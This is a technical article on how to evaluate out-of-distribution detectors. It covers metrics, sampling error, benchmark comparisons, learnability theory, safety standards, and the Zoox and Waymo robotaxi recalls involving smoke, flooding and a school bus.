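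### What the usual measures hide

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR@95. Suppose one detector scores 80% of the unknown images below every known image and the other 20% above every known image. Its AUROC is 0.80 and its FPR@95 is 20%. If a second detector's known and unknown scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and its AUROC is also 0.80, its FPR@95 is about 68%.

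AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If all known images score between 0.9991 and 0.9999 and all unknown ones between 0.9980 and 0.9990, AUROC is a perfect 1, but a tiny change in the scores could put every image on the wrong side of the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes the Area Under the Threshold Curve, which penalises poor separation. But any such measure depends on the scale of the scores. To compare energy with MSP, testers first have to bring both into the same range, and how they do this can affect which one ranks higher.

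FPR@95 describes one threshold and fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the results table can't show whether 5% is tolerable.

Precision does show the false alarms, but only for the mixture of images in the test. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs is unknown, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the unknown inputs and a share $a$ of the known ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

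The area under the precision–recall curve depends on $\pi$ in the same way, as does the wilderness impact used for object detectors.

### Ten unknowns in 10,000 frames

Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames, 10 of which show an unknown object. Its detector accepts 95% of known frames and misses 17% of unknown ones, about what the classifier EVA02-L achieved on NINCO.

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
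| Known | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Unknown | 10 | about 8 |

Of the 507.8 alarms, 8.3 are correct, a precision of 1.6%. On a test with 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown frames, the same detector would raise 250 false alarms and 4,150 correct ones, a precision of 94%. FPR@95 would be 17% in both cases, and AUROC would also be the same.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 8 of the 9,990 known frames, or one in 1,200. It would need a threshold that raises far fewer alarms, and it would then miss more than 17% of the unknowns. To set that threshold with 100 known frames below it, the tester would need about 120,000 known frames in the validation set.

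Whether 1.6% precision is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. At ten frames per second, 10,000 frames last about 17 minutes, and a car that braked for 500 false alarms in that time would be undriveable. The same result would be very good for an annotator looking for new classes, who could find eight of the ten unknowns by checking 508 frames instead of 10,000.

Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Five hundred flagged frames might be 50 separate alarms of ten frames each. A driving test should therefore count separate alarms as well as flagged frames, just as segmentation tests count obstacles as well as pixels.

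### The open-set classification rate

AUROC, FPR@95 and the precision of the flags don't depend on whether the model gives the known images the right labels. Dhamija, Günther and Boult addressed this in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) with the open-set classification rate (OSCR), a curve adapted from face recognition. At each threshold it plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false positive rate:

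$$\text{CCR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{known images accepted with the right label}}{\text{all known images}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{unknown images accepted}}{\text{all unknown images}}$$

To illustrate this with the twenty made-up scores from the first section, suppose the classifier mislabels two of the ten known images, those scoring 0.95 and 0.76.

| Threshold | Unknown accepted (FPR) | Known accepted | Known accepted with the right label (CCR) |
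|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.84 | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.62 | 40% | 100% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.84 to 0.76 accepts one more known image and one more unknown image. The classifier mislabels the known image, so the number of correct classifications does not increase. The curve ends at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, here 80%.

The area under the curve is the probability that a random known image gets the right label and scores higher than a random unknown one. This holds for 72 of the 100 pairs, so the area is 0.72, compared with an AUROC of 0.89. *GHOST* (2025) reports this area but warns that it has many of AUROC's faults, because it combines all thresholds while a system uses only one. *OpenAUC* (2022) aims to improve the whole curve, which makes sense for a general-purpose method whose users will choose different thresholds,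 but less sense for a particular vehicle.

Researchers who prefer to report a single point have two main options. *SmoothOperator* reports CCR where FPR is 5%. Finding this point requires the test unknowns, so it allows a fair comparison of methods but doesn't predict how they would perform in use. *GHOST* also reports FPR where CCR is 95% of the classifier's ordinary accuracy. A tester can set this threshold without any unknowns because it accepts 95% of the correctly classified known images, the same rule that Averly and Chao used.

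*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends a logarithmic axis for the false positive rate (FPR) because most applications need very low values. Some methods have no results at these values because they give too many images a probability that rounds to 1, and no threshold can separate those images. The correct classification rate (CCR) can hide poor results on rare known classes because classes with more test images count for more.

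### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows how many of the accepted answers are wrong, which OSCR doesn't show because it scores known and unknown images separately. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. When the test includes unknowns, every accepted unknown counts as wrong.

The two detectors in the earlier thousand-image example each give one point on such a curve. Detector A accepted 780 images and got 96 of them wrong, so its coverage is 78% and its risk is 12.3%. Detector B's coverage is 76% and its risk is 10.5%. A fifth of the 1,000 images were unknown. If only one image in 1,000 is unknown and the flagging rates stay the same, A's risk falls to 10.0% and B's to 2.9%. Nearly all the remaining errors are then mislabelled known images, which B is much better at flagging. A tester can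 calculate such figures from an existing test by giving each unknown image less weight.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, because one wrong answer among the first ten accepted images gives a risk of 10%. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed a variant, AUGRC, which divides the number of wrong accepted answers by the number of all inputs instead of accepted ones. In a test of 1,000 images, one wrong accepted answer then adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, however few images the system has accepted.

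*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), by Jaeger and colleagues, used risk and coverage to compare OOD detectors with methods for catching ordinary errors. MSP beat more elaborate scores on most kinds of shift. OOD detectors did better only on new classes from visually different data. These results agree with Averly and Chao's.

The choice of known images also affects these comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) leaves misclassified known images out of its OOD tests and scores them separately, so that a detector gets no credit for flagging ordinary mistakes as unknowns. But leaving these images out also removes difficult ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, and nearly all of these networks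 had a higher average AUROC when the known images included only those they had classified correctly. Results with and without the misclassified images are therefore not comparable.

### The sampling error of FPR@95

FPR@95 is a proportion, so with $n$ independently drawn unknown images and a fixed threshold its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true rate. The limit follows because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, it is 1.95 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of at most about 3.9 points either side.

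Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 larger test sets. The results varied about as much as the formula predicts. With EVA02-L, the ranking of 21 detectors on a subset had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking on the full set. On Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, however, the two best detectors were less than 3 points apart on each of the eight main classifiers, so their order may be due to chance.

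However, these subsets contain images from the same classes as the full set, so the experiment shows only how much FPR@95 changes with the choice of images. A user also needs to know how much it would change if the classes were different.

### Images of one class fail together

A detector that accepts one Galápagos fur seal will probably accept the next, so a second picture of a fur seal adds little information. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. With $n$ images in classes of equal size $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between errors on images of the same class, the effective sample size is

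$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, or about 92 per class. Assuming $\rho = 0.3$, the divisor is about 28 and the effective sample size is about 208. For an FPR@95 of 16.9%, the standard error rises from 0.5 points to 2.6, and the 95% interval widens from about ±1 point to about ±5 points.

The correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ is an assumption. The effective sample size would be about 580 with $\rho = 0.1$ and about 127 with $\rho = 0.5$. Miss rates on NINCO range from 0% to 98% by class, which suggests that the correlation is substantial. Unequal class sizes usually reduce the effective sample size further.

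More pictures of the same 64 classes would hardly help, because the effective sample could not exceed $64/0.3$, or about 213, however many were added. Fi-ImageNet-1k has a ninth as many images but 522 classes, so its effective sample is about 600 under the same assumption. It is therefore probably the more precise of the two test sets, although its images are less typical of what a camera would record.

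Testers can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling whole classes:

1. Draw 64 classes at random from the 64 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the images of the drawn classes and calculate FPR@95 at the fixed threshold.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The way to compare two detectors is to calculate both rates on each draw and record the difference, because both detectors face the same hard classes. For example, one detector might have an FPR@95 of 17% and the other 20%, each with an interval of about 5 points either side. The intervals overlap a lot, but if the first detector is better on 50 of the 64 classes, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Publishing the number of accepted and rejected images for each class lets readers do this calculation without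 the images.

The average also needs to be defined, because pooling all images gives large classes more weight, while averaging the per-class rates counts each class equally. The two results can differ by several points if the largest classes are unusually easy or hard.

Resampling classes doesn't capture variation between training runs. OpenOOD v1.5, the image benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, trained each method three times on all but its largest dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on near unknowns had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, compared with 0.25 points for MSP. A single run could therefore rank Mahalanobis several places too high or too low.

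### Baselines and tuning

A new detector should be compared with simple baselines on the same network. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest logit, energy, a Mahalanobis score and the distance to the nearest training features (KNN) cover the main approaches and require little computation. If the new method also changes how the network is trained, the baselines should be tested on a network trained the same way.

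OpenOOD v1.5 shows how much training can affect a comparison of detectors. On near unknowns for ImageNet-1K, MSP had an AUROC of 76.0% with a standard ResNet-50. ASH, which removes most of a layer's activations before scoring, reached 78.2% on the same network. Training with AugMix, which distorts and mixes training images and was not designed for OOD detection, raised MSP to 77.5%. ASH and AugMix together reached 82.2%. A paper that compared ASH on the AugMix network with MSP on the standard one could credit ASH with the full gain of 6.2 points, although ASH adds only 2.2 points on the standard network and 4.7 on the AugMix one.

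Many detectors have adjustable settings, which earlier papers often tuned on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside known and unknown images for tuning, and the classes in these images don't appear among the test unknowns. For ImageNet, the tuning unknowns come from OpenImage-O, whose remaining images form one of the test sets, so the tuning may still suit that set better than the others.

Equal tuning budgets are harder to arrange than separate data. The search in *One Model, Many Behaviors* covers 5 settings for KNN and 42 for GEN, a score based on entropy, while MSP has nothing to tune. Using the default settings isn't neutral either, because developers usually chose them for networks with standard training, so the study retuned every detector for each network. A fair comparison gives each method the same validation data and a similar limit on tuning time or settings tried, and reports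 what each one used.

The outlier data used in training can affect a score more than the choice of detector. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the outlier training data also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification of familiar classes. Version 1.5 removed the overlap, but the training outliers still resemble some of the test data. In the test with CIFAR-100 as the known data, the training outliers came from ImageNet classes, and one of the two near test sets was TinyImageNet. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.3% on near unknowns, compared with 81.1% for the best detector added to an ordinary network. On far unknowns, it scored 81.4%, behind several methods that used no outliers.

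### Whether rankings hold across datasets

Zhang and colleagues found that no detector performed best in every case. The table gives AUROC on near and far unknowns for six of the detectors they added to ordinary networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
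| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 78.7% / 91.3% | 72.1% / 92.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

ASH is the worst of the six on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K. The larger network used on ImageNet-1K can't fully explain this, because ASH also does well with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset. KNN has the highest near score on CIFAR-10 but is 5 points behind MSP on ImageNet-1K. A method developed only on CIFAR therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it on larger images and more classes.

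The ranking of detectors also depends on how far the unknowns are from the known classes. On ImageNet-1K, ViM is 7 points better than MSP on far unknowns and 4 points worse on near ones. Some of that reversal may be due to flawed test data, because one of the two near sets is the hard part of SSB, where over 40% of images contain known objects.

Zhang and colleagues report that near unknowns remain harder to detect than far ones. For ImageNet this finding is partly circular, because they sorted the test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them. They sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, and there the finding sometimes fails to hold. On CIFAR-100, MSP had a higher AUROC on near unknowns (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%).

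Changing the ground truth can also change how methods rank. MOS, which sorts images into groups of classes before classifying them, scored 3 points lower than MSP on near unknowns for ImageNet-1K. It scored 5 points higher than MSP when the test also included known classes with changed appearance, as full-spectrum detection requires.

### Whether rankings hold across networks

ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, got much worse on vision transformers, while a relative version of the Mahalanobis score improved. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on those networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that ASH may suit ResNets in particular, rather than convolutional networks in general. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, ASH accepted 95.7% of the unknowns with a ViT and 95.9% with ConvNeXt, which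 is convolutional. MSP accepted about 78% with both.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned ViT. They used four sets of known classes from CIFAR and TinyImageNet. For each test condition, they ranked the detectors and grouped those whose average ranks did not differ significantly. On both networks, scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified known images. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were among the best for unknowns close to the known classes, while methods that use distances or directions in the feature space did best for more distant ones.

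The ViT results are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, GradNorm and a reconstruction-error method are consistently competitive under stronger shifts, while according to its conclusion, probability-based scores remain competitive throughout. A detector that does well on one test can also do poorly on another. In OpenOOD v1.5, GradNorm had an AUROC of 90.3% on far unknowns for ImageNet-1K but 54.9%, barely above chance, on near unknowns for CIFAR-10.

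Grouping detectors that the data can't separate is more honest than naming a winner by half a point, but the groups depend on debatable choices. The study treats AURC and AUGRC on the same images as separate test conditions. The two metrics largely measure the same thing, so this probably makes some differences look more significant than they are. The study also includes resized scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, which OpenOOD v1.5 excludes because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect. A detector can also be in the top group because there was too little data to tell it from the best.

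Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the network's learned features matter more than the scoring rule. *One Model, Many Behaviors* supports this with an analysis of why AUROC varied across its 56 networks, 21 detectors and four groups of unknowns. The group of unknowns explained 34% of the variation, the particular pairing of network and detector 21%, the network by itself 10%, and the detector by itself 7%. Without the near unknowns, the pairing's share rose to about 34%. The exact shares depend on which networks the study included, some of which had unusual training and low accuracy.

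Detectors can perform worse on a more accurate network. One newer training recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC across all detectors and test sets from 89.1% to 74.3%. A team that updates its classifier therefore has to rerun the detection test, even if the detector's code stays the same.

### What a report must state

1. The ground truth, including the list of known classes and how the test treats known images with changed appearance.
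2. The known data behind the threshold, the intended acceptance rate, and the rate on known test images.
3. Which class is positive, and whether a high score means familiar or unfamiliar.
4. The number of images and classes in each set of unknowns, the contaminated share, and the results for each class.
5. FPR@95 and AUROC for near and far unknowns separately, and accuracy on the known classes.
6. A measure that combines recognition and rejection, with the proportion of unknowns if the measure depends on it.
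7. The expected number of false and correct alarms at a realistic rate of unknowns, with the source of that rate.
8. Confidence intervals from resampling whole classes, and the number of training runs.
9. The exact network weights, the training recipe and the pretraining data.
10. The baselines, the settings tried for each method, and the data used to choose between them.
11. Every use of outlier images or negative words in training, tuning or threshold setting, and their overlap with the test classes.
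12. The time and memory that the detector adds per image. In OpenOOD v1.5, some methods took orders of magnitude longer than others, which could rule them out for a moving vehicle.

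## What a test result shows about a deployed system

A detector that flags every unknown object in a test may still miss unknown objects in use, because the test objects are almost never a fair sample of what the system will meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes for variety and difficulty. The obstacles in road tests are mostly things that researchers could put on a road, so boxes and stuffed toys are more common than burning buildings.

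The choice of test images can bias a result in either direction. The 65% miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k comes from objects that had already fooled a person, so it is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. A test full of house numbers and textures would probably give a rate that is too low. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a car will miss an unfamiliar object on the streets where it drives.

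### No misses on 300 kinds of object

Suppose the tester really could draw kinds of object at random. If the detector misses a share $p$ of all kinds, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independently drawn ones is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. With no misses on 300 kinds, the miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. One miss raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

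The number of kinds matters more than the number of pictures, as with the images in NINCO. With 300 pictures of only ten kinds, the limit could be as high as 26%.

A detector can also have a low miss rate over kinds of unknown object but a high miss rate over encounters with them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and the detector misses ten of them, or 1%. If plastic sheeting is one of the ten and accounts for 30% of encounters, the detector misses at least 30% of the unknown objects it encounters.

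Most importantly, the limit applies only to the population the kinds came from. If the tester drew them from a catalogue of road debris, a perfect result is no evidence of how the system handles animals. Recording ordinary drives where the system will operate and labelling every unknown object would give a better sample, but this is slow. If a vehicle meets one such object per 1,000 km, 300 encounters take 300,000 km, and passing the same object ten times counts as one encounter.

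### Whether a detector can come with a guarantee

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the need for a representative sample. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when one is possible. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on known data, and testing mixes in a share $\alpha$ of unknown data. For a classifier $h$, the overall risk combines the error on known and unknown inputs:

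$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is "learnable" if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the known training data grow. The algorithm must do this for every permitted pairing of known and unknown distributions, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pairing.

If known and unknown inputs can follow any pair of distributions, no algorithm trained only on known inputs can reliably learn the best classifier in a non-trivial family, because the two kinds of input may overlap. Suppose 10% of known images and 10% of unknown ones are too blurred to tell apart. When 10% of inputs are unknown, accepting the blurred images causes errors on 1% of all inputs, and flagging them causes errors on 9%. When 90% are unknown, the two error rates are reversed. The training data contain no unknown images, so they can't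 be used to determine which rule is better.

Fang and colleagues prove that removing the overlap does not make detection learnable if the classifiers have limited capacity and can accept infinitely many different inputs. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-sized colour pictures, so meeting it provides little practical reassurance.

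These theorems rule out a universal guarantee from known data alone. They don't show that a particular detector will do badly on a particular road, and they don't cover training with outlier images. The extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues' *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also shows that detection is learnable, with a suitable family of classifiers, when a fixed gap separates known from unknown inputs. Near unknowns may overlap with known classes, and it is still an open question whether detecting them is feasible.

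In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the amount of training data needed depend on the pairing of known and unknown inputs. Even then, detection is not always learnable when the two do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It is learnable if every unknown input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every known one. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

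To use this guarantee, someone has to know $\tau$, and there may be no gap at all, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' network. A test can find unknowns that violate an assumed gap, but it can't establish that no others exist. The guarantee therefore depends on the same kind of claim about untested objects that the tester was trying to avoid.

### Operational design domains and the standards

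Developers can narrow the claim a test has to support by restricting the system to an operational design domain, such as one city in dry weather on roads with speed limits up to 40 mph. The test then has to represent only those conditions. But snow is much easier to exclude from the domain than fallen cargo such as a mattress, because no forecast or map shows where cargo will fall.

ISO 21448, the international standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when glare obscures a working camera's view. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the developers identify the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, improve the system or restrict its use, and test the result. For unknown ones, they must search, for example with long test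 drives and randomised simulations, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep monitoring the system after release.

By the rule of three, a fleet must drive for about 300,000 hours without any hazardous behaviour to show with 95% confidence that such behaviour occurs less than once in 100,000 hours. After a major software update, the developers may have to restart the count unless they can argue that the earlier hours still apply.

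In ISO 21448, "unknown" means unknown to the developers, while the rest of the field uses it for things such as classes the network wasn't trained on. A fur seal in NINCO is unknown in the second sense but familiar to the tester. Under the standard, a test set of unfamiliar objects is therefore a collection of known scenarios. It can show that a monitor handles things somebody thought of, but evidence about unknown scenarios has to come from driving in conditions that nobody selected.

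ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to vehicle components that use AI. It calls for a safety argument that links the component's requirements to evidence from its data, tests and performance in use. Neither document sets a pass mark for AUROC or FPR@95, so a developer who cites such a score has to explain which hazard it relates to and why the test data represent the operating conditions.

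### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas. Zoox describes the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the recall form it filed with the US road-safety regulator. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, which had no cones around it. The vehicle entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under remote guidance, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes.

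According to the report, the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That wording doesn't specify whether detection or response failed, and the report's field for the cause is blank. NHTSA's letter to Zoox mentions only a failure to detect, but gives no evidence that this was the problem. The hard braking shows that the vehicle eventually reacted to something, which could have been the smoke, a fire engine or a person.

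Each possible cause calls for a different test:

- If the perception software never registered the smoke, recordings of smoke would have exposed the failure. Of the datasets for unfamiliar objects, even DriveOSS, with its rain and snow, has no smoke category.
- If it registered the smoke too late, the same recordings would have exposed this only if the tester had scored how far away the vehicle was at the first flag.
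- If it registered the smoke in time and the planner drove on, only a test of the whole vehicle or a simulation of it would have helped.

The missing cones are a reason to test all four combinations of smoke and cones, with each present or absent. A vehicle that recognises emergency scenes mainly by their cones would pass every smoke test that included cones. It is not stated whether Zoox's software relied on them.

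The filing mentions an "existing capability" for heavy smoke, so the developers had already thought of the hazard. It also describes the event as the only one of its kind that Zoox had experienced, but doesn't give the number of kilometres driven or smoky scenes passed, so readers can't calculate a rate. Zoox released a software update on 15 July, 25 days after the event. Neither the amended report nor the first version, which Zoox filed with NHTSA on 8 July, describes how the company tested the update.

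### Water on a 40 mph road

The Waymo case is clearer. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions several taxis in flooded streets, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 driving systems, describes one event. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed.

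A perception test would have counted this as a success, because the system detected the water. A drive towards a flooded lane, on a closed course or in simulation, would have exposed the failure if the vehicle had to stop short of the water to pass. The report doesn't explain why the vehicle continued. The planner may have treated the detection only as a reason for caution, or the system may have estimated that the water was shallow. In the second case, testing would also have had to cover different water depths.

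As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation", in effect its operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles off faster roads at times and places with a higher flood risk. The final remedy was still being developed on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter of that date, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

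Later that month, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended its service there. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride by one of the newspaper's videographers, whose car got stuck in water three times. Once, unlike the vehicle in April, it entered the water at normal speed. This suggests that the car failed to detect the water, but a passenger's account isn't enough to confirm this. It also isn't clear whether these streets count as the "higher speed roadways" in the recall.

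Waymo told AJC that the flooding began before any flash-flood advisory went out, and that such alerts are only one of its inputs. The company didn't answer a question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. Limiting a vehicle's operating domain protects it only if the operator learns in time that conditions have moved outside that domain.

Developers can test such a restriction by replaying data from past storms. For each flooded road, they compare the time the water arrived with the time the restriction would have taken effect. They should also report how many hours of service on dry roads the restriction would have prevented, because closing the whole city whenever rain is forecast would score perfectly on the first measure.

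### Stopping for harmless objects

Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-injury records, which found that Waymo and Zoox vehicles had injured dozens of test drivers in a year. The injuries included sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. The records are incomplete and cover vehicles in testing, so we can't use them to calculate an injury rate for passengers. Engadget also mentions a University of California, Irvine report on dangerous stops for harmless roadside objects.

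Braking for phantom debris and braking for a plastic bag are different errors. Detecting debris that isn't there is a false alarm under any ground truth. A plastic bag may be an unknown object, in which case the detector is right to flag it under the label-based rule, but the car still shouldn't brake hard for it. Even a perfect detector of unknown objects would therefore cause needless stops if the planner treated every flag as an obstacle.

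Because dangerous unknowns are rare, a driving test needs far more harmless encounters than dangerous ones. Matched pairs are useful, such as deep water and a shallow puddle, smoke from a fire and steam from a manhole, or a concrete block and an empty carton. A vehicle that stops for both objects in a pair hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. The test report should give needless stops per 1,000 km alongside the share of dangerous objects avoided, and count hard braking separately from gentle slowing.

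### From the flag to a safe stop

A correct flag is useless if it comes too late. With speed $v$, a delay $t$ between the object becoming visible and the brakes acting, and deceleration $a$, the vehicle needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with a delay of half a second and moderate braking at 3 m/s², $d$ is about 62 m. Hard braking at 6 m/s² reduces it to 36 m, if the road has enough grip. A method that takes 7.7 seconds per image, as SAFe does, would need about 190 m with moderate braking. The tester should therefore score the detector on objects at least $d$ away, where they are small in the image, instead of averaging over all frames.

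The rest of the chain needs a moving vehicle or a simulator, partly because a car that reacts to its own flags sees objects from different positions than a recording does. Here is an invented result for 100 approaches to a hazard:

| Stage | Runs that passed this and all earlier stages |
|---|---|
| The system flagged the hazard | 97 |
| It did so with enough distance to stop | 88 |
| The planner chose to stop | 80 |
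| The vehicle stopped short of the hazard | 78 |
| It waited until there was a safe way on | 75 |

A perception test would give a score of 97%, although a quarter of the runs failed. The table shows that earlier flags and a changed planner are the place to start, because they could recover up to 17 runs, while a better novelty score could recover at most three at the first stage. Even 100 successes in 100 runs would only support a failure rate below about 3%, and only for hazards, speeds and weather like those in the test.

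The last row matters because a vehicle can react correctly at first and then make an error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo vehicle that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Both this vehicle and the one at the flooded road would have passed a test that ended once the vehicle had slowed down.

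The pass criterion also has to specify where the vehicle may stop. The Zoox robotaxi stopped, but inside an emergency scene, and the recall report lists impeding first responders as a risk.

### Turning field encounters into test cases

Waymo found the school-bus event through field monitoring. A fleet that saves only the moments its detector flagged will never collect the detector's misses, so it needs other triggers, such as hard braking, calls for remote help, passenger complaints and disagreement between sensors. People should also check a random sample of driving in which none of these occurred.

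Developers should run the current software on a new encounter and record the result before they add the encounter to the training data and to the tests that every later version must pass. The current version has never trained on the event, so its result is evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar situations. If a later version handles the same fire scene, the repair works, but the scene is no longer evidence about unfamiliar situations. Developers can vary the smoke, the cones and the position of the fire engine to check whether the repair works beyond that one recording.

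The log also helps to estimate how much of the world is still missing from the tests. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If a fleet has logged 2,000 encounters with unknown objects, and 140 kinds have appeared only once, that chance is about 7%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it fails when the service expands to a new city. It also leaves out kinds of object that the vehicles pass without anyone noticing, and the random checks are the main way to find those.
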